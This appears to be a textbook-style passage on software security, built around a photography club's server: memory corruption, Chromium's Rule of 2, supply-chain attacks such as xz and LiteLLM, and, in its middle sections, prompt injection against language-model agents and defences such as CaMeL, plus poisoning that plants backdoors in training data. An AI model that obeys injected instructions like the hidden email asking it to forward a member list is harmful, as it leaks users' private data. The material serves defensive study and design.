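Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret, and the server deletes the pair. Passwords have 32 bits, so an attacker has to guess among 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities. He then lets the attacker flip one bit of the server's memory, once and at any moment, outside a few protected cells.

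One version of the server uses linked lists. Each entry takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and a link to the next entry. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker stores several pairs and arranges for one of them to be directly in front of the victim's.
2. They flip a bit in a link so that it points one cell too far. The server now reads the attacker's secret as a password and the victim's password as a link.
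3. The attacker sends their own secret as a password. The server finds a match and marks the three cells as free, which involves writing an address into the link cell. This replaces the victim's password with the address, 12 in Dullien's example.
4. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

Apart from the flipped bit, these are all ordinary requests. The server never runs its code in an unexpected order, so a defence that only watches for unexpected jumps would miss the attack.

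The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, without links. Dullien proves that an attacker who flips a bit there gains nothing they couldn't get with at most 10,000 extra requests. Even if all of those requests were guesses, the attacker would have only about a 2.3 in a million chance of finding a given password. This version is slower, since the server may have to search all 5,000 entries for each request.

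This is a toy program with one security rule, and real attackers may corrupt far more than one bit. But it shows that the same fault can be harmless or disastrous depending on how the programmer arranged the data. In real software, it is very hard to tell which faults are harmless. Dullien lists several flaws that many experts thought were impossible to exploit until somebody exploited them, so it is safer to assume that an attacker can use any memory corruption.

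### Chromium's Rule of 2

Since nobody can count on finding every flaw, engineers also try to limit what a flaw can do. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a policy for this. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a piece of code to have no more than two of these properties:

- *Untrustworthy inputs*, which have a complicated format or come from a source that the program can't verify.
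- *An unsafe language*, such as C or C++, which doesn't stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should be using.
- *High privilege*, such as the ability to do anything that the user's account can do.

A web server with Heartbleed had all three: packets from strangers, code in C, and access to the site's private key. If the code had been in a memory-safe language, the program would normally have stopped when it tried to copy past the end of the message, instead of leaking its memory.

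The club could build its picture server in two ways. In design A, the main program decodes uploaded PNG files itself. In design B, a sandboxed process decodes each file into a plain grid of pixels and passes the grid to the main program. All the code is in C.

| Code | Untrustworthy input? | Unsafe language? | High privilege? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A: main program decodes the PNG | Yes | Yes | Yes |
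| Design B: sandboxed process decodes the PNG | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design B: main program reads the pixel grid | Hardly, because the format is so simple | Yes | Yes |

Design A breaks the rule. In design B, an attacker may still take over the decoder, but can then only send the main program a grid of pixels. For a thumbnail of 200 by 150 pixels, at four bytes per pixel, the main program expects exactly 120,000 bytes and rejects anything else. OpenSSL lacked this kind of check, but here it is almost the only one the privileged code needs. Chromium recommends this arrangement for PNG files. It accepts the risk of bugs in the code that reads simple messages because that code is small and easy to test.

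The club could also satisfy the rule by keeping design A and rewriting the decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Accepting only files cryptographically verified as coming from a trusted organisation would satisfy it too, but that wouldn't work for an upload form.

The rule is mainly about memory errors. That priority was sensible, since as of March 2019 only about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption. But a server written in any language can mishandle a file name containing "../", which leads out of Ana's folder and perhaps into Ben's.

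Chromium doesn't fully follow its own rule. Its networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles data from anywhere on the internet, and has no sandbox by default. The developers could run a separate networking process for each site, but this would greatly increase the number of processes. They also acknowledge that the rule is keeping some features from shipping. The rule dates from 2019. Willison (2025) notes in *Chromium Docs* that it resembles his warning about language models, which can mistake text in their input for instructions.

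### Evidence on memory-safe languages

Google's Android team has been writing more of its new code in Rust and less in C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The team has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

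The one Rust flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a picture decoder, in a block of code marked "unsafe", where Rust allows some risky operations. The team fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable anyway, because the allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that crash the program if it accesses them. Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they were as prone to memory-safety flaws as C, they would contain about 200.

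These are the company's own figures, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. The rate for Rust is also based on a single bug, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The evidence that the language matters is still strong, because chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Finding one bug is statistically compatible with an expected number of up to about 5.6, which would still make Rust's rate around 900 times lower.

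Rust also seems to save work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that the team rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. But over 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, so Rust's memory safety does not address them.

### Formats that nobody can change

The club can't follow the LangSec advice by replacing PNG with something simpler, because it has to accept the formats its members' phones and cameras produce. It can't be very strict either, because members will complain if the server rejects slightly malformed pictures that open everywhere else.

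In 1981, the engineer Jon Postel advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. According to *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, he wanted to help independently written network programs work together. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that misreadings of this advice helped to spread insecurity. Thomson (2017), in *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, accepts that tolerance helps programs work together but warns that it can damage a protocol in the long term. For example, several web servers implemented TLS incorrectly so that they would work with Internet Explorer.

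Design B avoids much of this conflict. The format can stay complicated and the decoder can be as tolerant as members like, because the decoder has no privileges useful to an attacker. However, the sandboxed process has to *convert* the picture. If it only approved the PNG and passed on the original bytes, the main program would have to parse them again, and the two parsers might interpret them differently, as the browsers did with the certificate.

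Conversion also loses whatever the simple format can't hold. A single grid of pixels has no animation, and a web page with scripts would stop working if reduced to such a simple form, which is why Chromium processes whole pages inside sandboxes. Members will also want their original files back. The server can store and return those files without parsing them, but anyone who downloads Ana's file then has to decode it on their own computer.

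## What changes when a language model reads the input?

A large language model can follow an attacker's instructions while working as designed, whereas a picture decoder does what an attacker wants only if its code has a flaw. Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, first to continue whatever text it receives and then to follow instructions in ordinary language, which attackers can also write.

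Suppose the photography club's administrator gets an assistant built on a language model. It reads the club's mail, can open the members' private files and can send messages. Engineers call this an *agent*, a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A stranger emails the club to ask about membership and, in tiny white letters at the bottom, tells the assistant to forward the members' address list to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the stranger has carried out a *prompt injection*, which means placing text in a model's input that the model follows as if it were its user's instruction.

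### Instructions and data in one stream

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces how a typical agent builds its input. The *runtime*, the ordinary software around the model, puts the agent's standing instructions, saved memories, tool descriptions and the user's request into a list of messages. The model reads the list and may output a tool call, such as one to open an email. The runtime then adds the email's text to the same list and calls the model again. The operator can include a warning not to obey anything in an email, but the warning is only more text, and later text can override it.

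Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a stranger's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Willison knows of no reliable way to do the same inside a language model.

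The remedies for the picture decoder don't help much either. A memory-safe language doesn't help because the attack involves no memory error. A strict recogniser can reject a malformed picture, but "please forward the address list" is a valid sentence, and whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it.

At first, people mostly worried about users who persuaded a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone other than the user, who leaves instructions where the model will later read them. They called this *indirect prompt injection* and compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. In one demonstration, text that visitors to a web page could not see influenced Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page.

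They list search results, emails, imported code, images, and text that a user copies from a website as entry points. A short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and an email can act as a worm by telling an assistant to send the same instructions to other people. They demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they work.

Tool descriptions also belong on the list, since the runtime includes them in the model's input. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, lets users install "skills". These are written guides to a task, and they may come with programs. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report of hundreds of malicious skills.

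Indirect injection has since affected commercial products. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which an email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Defences that try to recognise malicious text have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them.

Some newer models resist the standard attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without any special defence, each on 949 cases containing injections. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The paper warns against reading the zero as immunity, because its test may lack the attacks that would work.

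### Taking away one power at a time

The club's assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can act on the outside world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these powers in one session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's example is also a mail assistant. The rule is based on Chromium's Rule of 2 and Willison's similar warning about a "lethal trifecta".

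If the assistant opens only mail from members, the stranger's email doesn't reach the model directly. But a member might forward that email, or lose control of their own account. The assistant also can't answer anyone who wants to join the club.

If the assistant has **no access to private data**, so that it reads all the mail but can't open the files or the address list, the attacker has little to steal. The assistant can still send messages, though, and an email from the club's address asking members to pay their fees into a new bank account would probably fool some of them. Meta's rule covers this case only because it groups "sensitive systems" with private data. The club's mail account is a sensitive system, so the assistant would need a separate account that nobody trusts.

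If the assistant can only write drafts, it can't leak the address list unless the administrator approves a message that contains it. The attacker can still corrupt what she reads, for example by making the assistant describe a fake invoice as genuine. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a draft can also hide private data in invisible characters.

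A designer could easily overlook that a chatbot can leak private data through an image link. If the chatbot's answer includes a link to an image on an attacker's server, displaying the answer may fetch the image, and the link itself can carry the data there. An assistant with no "send" button may therefore still have an exit point.

If a job needs all three powers, Meta wants a person or some equally reliable check to approve the agent's actions. An agent can also swap one power for another partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. It can't get the connections back, because an instruction it picked up on the web may still be in its input.

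Meta offers no measurements, so the case for the rule rests on the argument that it breaks the chain from hostile text through private data to an outside action. That argument is sound for data theft. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't stop misinformation or the agent's own mistakes, and that users may approve a warning without reading it. The main practical difficulty is that most people want an assistant with all three powers.

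### Six designs that limit the consequences

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work from a similar principle, that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
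|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, if every action on the list is safe |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Getting their own document into the wrong pile |
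| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupting the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before it reads anything untrusted | Changing the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influencing the steps before the deletion |

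Map-reduce limits what an attacker can do by narrowing the model's output. Suppose the assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the club's treasurer. An isolated model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. This resembles Bernstein's argument that an attacker who took over the address extractor's code gained nothing new.

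Planning first limits some agents more than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it would rarely inconvenience the user of a mail assistant, because strangers' emails shouldn't decide which actions the assistant takes. But an agent that plans first and answers questions from a database can't look at the first results and decide to search again.

### CaMeL step by step

The best-known version of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind. It builds on the dual design that Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed. Suppose the administrator asks the assistant to send Ben the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that his address and the document's name are in the minutes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

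1. A *privileged* model sees the request but not the minutes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the minutes, extract the address, extract the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the text of the minutes in a variable that the privileged model can refer to by name but never reads.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the minutes and returns an address and a document name.
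4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the minutes, so it carries the same warning as the minutes.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send the document immediately if the recipient is on a trusted list, and otherwise ask the administrator.

The first three steps protect the *control flow*, meaning which actions happen and in what order. If somebody slips "delete all mail" into the minutes, nothing happens, because the program has no line that deletes mail. The 2023 design stopped there. The CaMeL paper pointed out that injected text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Ben's, and the unchanged program then sends the document to the attacker. The last two steps are meant to catch this.

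CaMeL does not need either model to recognise an attack, which is its main advantage over a detector. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. But somebody has to write and update CaMeL's policies, and a user who sees too many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four others. Across five models, it lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with no defence. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to cope better when they have to plan without seeing untrusted data.

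*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. In its rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The rerun used an adapted version of the CaMeL code, which may partly explain the low completion rate.

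CaMeL also completed only 195 of the 629 tasks under attack, but that number is harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose contents the injection has replaced, so no defence could complete the task.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking section. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies, so their figures reflect only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

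Much of that disadvantage arises because the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of each tool's output to make the tests workable. The design can't handle some requests at all. If the administrator says "do whatever Ben asks in his email", the steps are in the untrusted text, so a program written beforehand can't contain them.

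Planning without seeing the input is even harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before every step.

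An attacker can still steer such an agent into the wrong branch, for instance with an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Policies help little, because nobody can tell what `click(x, y)` will do without knowing what is at that point on the screen.

### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that must not reveal whether a customer has a large balance. The program first sets "rich" to true, then changes it to false in a branch that runs only if the balance is small. The interpreter tags a value as secret when a secret-dependent branch changes it. If the balance is large, that branch never runs, so "rich" is not tagged as secret, and the program may send an email that reveals the answer.

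An injected email can't easily exploit this gap, because untrusted text plays no part in writing the program. The gap is more worrying if the privileged model is untrustworthy, as it might be when the agent is an advanced AI that its operators want to contain.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that information can't flow in ways the labels forbid unless the program explicitly relabels it. In AgentDojo's banking section, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both times the program had relabelled untrusted data as trustworthy, which the system permits because real tasks sometimes require it.

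A second gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinator's planner was never shown this instruction, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent the summary to both recipients.

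The fix is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels, with the tags intact. In a test on five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Performance in the task tests fell by a further 3.2 points on average with the separate channels. They reduced attack success only slightly compared with CaMeL on each agent in this test, but an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

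### Agents as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues suggest treating an agent like an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the runtime to the kernel, the core that checks every request. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, and the model's input to memory. On this view, the model doesn't have to be trustworthy, just as an operating system doesn't need its users to be honest.

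One study examined four OpenClaw-type agents, including one designed for security, one deliberately kept small and one that runs inside a protective wrapper. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in a single model input, much like an operating system that lets every program share the same memory. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities.

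Some of these protections are weak because they don't meet Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Agents of this type keep security guidance in text files that the runtime feeds to the model. Later text can override a rule in such a file, and nothing guarantees that the model will apply the rule every time. A check in the runtime can meet both requirements.

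Pirch and colleagues conclude that familiar techniques would fix many of the flaws, but that some things people want from agents are insecure by design. The comparison is also limited because a kernel can keep two programs' memory apart while both run, but nothing comparable separates two paragraphs within one model's input. Designers have to use two models instead, as CaMeL does.

### Training data as a slower input

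An attacker's text can also reach a model months before anyone uses it. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page may be able to add to it. *Poisoning* means planting documents in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. It can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

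*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) reports evidence that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of a model's training data, so larger datasets may not make poisoning harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They matched the amount of data to each model's size, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

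The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack worked if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. It worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

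The result undermines the idea that a large volume of data protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can corrupt any model in any way. Thirteen billion parameters is small by the standards of leading models, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Making a model write subtly insecure code, for example, might take many more documents. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the developer does.

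CaMeL's separation offers only partial protection here, because it relies on the privileged model to write a trustworthy program. A trigger in a stranger's email would reach only the quarantined model. But if the administrator copied the trigger into her own request, the privileged model would read it, and only the policy checks could stop a bad program from accessing the club's files.

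## What does each software dependency add?

The developers of a language model can at least filter the text they train it on. Most programmers install a code library without reading it, then run it with the full privileges of their own program. The photography club's image library could hurt the club in four ways:

- *An honest bug.* The author makes a mistake, as OpenSSL's programmers did with Heartbleed, and every program that uses the library inherits it.
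- *A malicious release.* Somebody with a genuine right to publish the library puts harmful code in it. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, describe an attacker who talked the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, into sharing publishing rights and then removed the maintainer.
- *A hijacked account.* An outsider steals a maintainer's credentials and publishes in their name. In July 2018 this happened to the JavaScript package eslint-scope, and the false release tried to send users' files to a remote server.
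- *Disappearance.* In March 2016 the author of left-pad, a tiny package that pads text to a given length, withdrew it. A large share of all JavaScript packages became unavailable because they relied on it, often without their authors knowing.

A stronger password protects the maintainer's account but doesn't prevent bugs, and a backup copy of the library helps only if the original disappears. Willison summarises Filippo Valsorda's survey of 18 attacks on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. Five began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. Four exploited automated jobs that outsiders could trigger, three happened after a maintainer gave access to the wrong person, and in one the attacker registered an expired domain name.

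### Seventy-nine packages and 39 maintainers

The club chose its image library but not the decompression library underneath. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far such chains extend in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, as it stood in April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. The average package named only 2.8 others as direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Installing a popular package meant trusting fewer maintainers, about 20.

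These packages also had more power than they needed. Any of them could run a script with the user's permissions during installation. Once installed, each had all the privileges of the program that used it, so a package for padding text could read files and open network connections.

Zimmermann and colleagues also counted how many packages depend on each package, directly or indirectly. Each of the five most influential packages reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of the registry. Event-stream was a fairly ordinary target, because it reached 5,466 packages and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

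These counts are eight years old, and the averages may have changed. But attacks in 2026 suggest that a few accounts can still affect a very large amount of software.

### The chance that at least one fails

Suppose an attacker has the same chance, p, of compromising each of n dependencies in a year, and that one success makes no other more or less likely. Each dependency stays safe with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the attacker compromises at least one is therefore

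1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% a year, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the result looks like this:

| Dependencies | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 79 | 7.6% |
| 500 | 39% |

A project with 500 dependencies that wanted to keep its risk at 1% would need p to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

The formula shows how small risks add up, but both of its assumptions are false. The chances aren't equal, because attackers choose their targets. In September 2026 the security team of the Rust package registry warned that somebody was inviting owners of popular packages to join fake video calls and getting them to install malware. Past victims may also be at greater risk. According to a Russian news report, *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts on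 GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to plant a credential stealer in November 2026. Accounts hit by a similar attack in October were about 1,000 times as likely as others to be among the 4,837.

Dependencies can also fail together, because one person often controls many packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) describes an attacker who used a single account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages.

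Shared control of packages lowers the chance of any compromise. If the 79 packages depend on 39 accounts, and each account has a 0.1% chance of falling to an attacker, the chance of at least one compromise is 3.8%, compared with 7.6% if each package had its own account. But a single stolen account may let the attacker corrupt several packages at once. If the malware also steals the credentials of everyone who installs it, the attacker can use them to corrupt more packages, so the chance of compromise rises for the remaining accounts.

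### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

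In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote-login service without an account.

OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, doesn't itself use xz. But several Linux distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises a machine's services. The systemd library they used for this loaded the xz library. The security of remote logins on those distributions therefore depended on a hobby project that OpenSSH's developers had never chosen.

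Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While testing a database, he noticed that logins took about half a second too long and used too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

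Jia Tan had earned the right to publish, so this attack required no stolen password, and a check of the publisher's identity would have passed. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. The added code collected passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials from each machine it ran on and sent them to the attacker.

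The attacker got in through a dependency that wasn't part of the product. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, traces the problem to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code before each release. LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it picked up a release that an attacker had already corrupted. All the build steps shared one environment, where any program could access the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Giving the scanner that access violated the principle of least privilege, because it only needed to read the code and report on it.

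Datadog Security Labs found that the same campaign had already passed through Trivy, npm and Checkmarx, another security company. It reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM. The formula's independence assumption would have been badly wrong here.

According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware was discovered because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself, which crashed a machine.

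The published figures disagree about the scale:

- LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure seems more reliable, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and gives separate times for the first report and the response.
- PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads. Daniel Hnyk, whose analysis Willison cites, counted 46,996 in 46 minutes. Neither is a count of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times.
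- OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives 434,000 affected software pipelines in an AI-generated summary. That is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads, unless it includes pipelines that use LiteLLM but never fetched the bad versions.

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were set to fetch the latest version. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions. LiteLLM's own build system did not specify exact versions. The company has since separated the stages of its build and begun replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones.

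### Larger attacks since then

The ChainDrop attack of August 2026 affected far more packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a popular data-storage library. A credential-stealing worm then spread from there to more than 430 packages. These packages are normally installed two billion times a month, but the malicious versions will have had far fewer installations.

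ChainDrop also defeated a newer defence called *provenance*, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Provenance would have exposed the LiteLLM attack to anyone who expected a record, because the attacker uploaded the files directly instead of using the project's normal release process. In ChainDrop, the attackers put their files into the project's official source code and let its own build system publish them, so the malicious packages came with valid signatures.

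Attackers had managed something similar in May 2026 with TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), they hijacked the release process without stealing any npm credentials. As security experts recommend, the process created a short-lived credential for each release, and the attackers' code used it. Provenance can show that a package came from the right release process, but it can't rule out tampering with the inputs to that process.

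### Thompson's compiler

Even if the club read every line of its dependencies' source code, it would still run machine code that a compiler produced. Anderson's panel worried about compilers in 1972. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code.

Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so each version of the compiler translates the next. Thompson's argument has three steps:

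1. A programmer changes the compiler so that it recognises the system's login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it. The login program's source looks innocent, but the change is visible in the compiler's source.
2. The programmer makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever it compiles a new compiler, it adds both tricks to the result.
3. The programmer compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both tricks from the source.

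The source is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both tricks. Even if a suspicious administrator reads every line of the source and recompiles it, the installed compiler will silently insert them into the new one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same reasoning applies to any program that handles other programs, and even to the instructions built into the processor.

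David Wheeler answered this argument in 2005 with a test called *diverse double-compiling*, which he developed further in his 2009 doctoral thesis. The test requires a second compiler, T, from a different source. Suppose the club suspects compiler A and has the source code that A was supposedly compiled from.

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, won't match A byte for byte, because T translates programs differently. But if T is honest, B behaves as the source specifies.
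2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A.

If A hasn't been tampered with, A and B are two translations of the same source code, so they should give identical output when they compile the same program. C should therefore match A exactly, provided that A came from compiling its own source and that the process is deterministic. If A contains Thompson's tricks, C won't match it.

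T can be slow, and even untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it lacks a matching trick. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way. Wheeler ran the test on GCC, a large compiler in everyday use. The test answers Thompson's main argument well, but a match only shows that the compiler corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read the source, and the test doesn't examine the processor.

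*Reproducible builds* apply a similar check to ordinary packages. If everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, independent groups can rebuild a package and compare results, and a corrupted build machine's file won't match the others. Most software needs some work first, because builds often include details such as the current time. Google's OSS Rebuild project, announced in July 2025, avoids some of this work by ignoring harmless differences, such as how a file was compressed. Willison counted 9,513 packages in its records at the time, a small fraction of the Python, JavaScript and Rust registries.

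Whether a rebuild can expose harmful code depends on where the code entered. In the xz attack, much of the hidden material was in the public source, disguised as test files, but the part that activated it was only in the archives that Jia Tan released. A rebuild from those archives would have reproduced the backdoor, while a rebuild from the public source would not have matched the distributed binary. In ChainDrop, the malicious files were in the official source, so a rebuild would have matched and would not have revealed them.

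### Is it safer to depend on less?

Writing its own code, as Thompson's conclusion suggests, would protect the club from a hijacked maintainer or a vanished package, but not from bugs, and the club's volunteers would probably make more of them. At Android's historical rate for C and C++, a home-made picture decoder of 10,000 lines would have about ten memory-safety flaws. The club would avoid an assumed 0.1% yearly chance of a malicious release, but its own code would almost certainly contain several flaws.

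A popular library also has many users who report problems and researchers who test it, though people can easily overestimate this advantage. OpenSSL was among the most widely used libraries, yet Heartbleed went unreported for about two years. Most Linux systems included xz, which one tired volunteer maintained. Popularity also attracts attackers, since one flaw in a common library works against thousands of sites. Few people would bother to study a decoder that only the club uses, though anyone who did could probably break in.

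The choice is easier for very small packages. Code to pad text takes a few lines, which a programmer can write and test in minutes. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that for some attacks, a package this small adds as much risk as a large one, because its maintainer can replace those few lines with anything. It makes sense to write such code in-house and keep using established libraries for difficult jobs such as encryption or decoding images.

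Risk depends on how many people maintain the packages as well as on how many packages there are. Ten packages from one careful team may be safer than three from three strangers, though an attacker who took over that team's account could compromise all ten. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that npm could halve the risk from compromised accounts by vetting about 140 of its more than 150,000 maintainers. Vetting the code would take more work, since a single new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would add up to over 100,000 changed lines.

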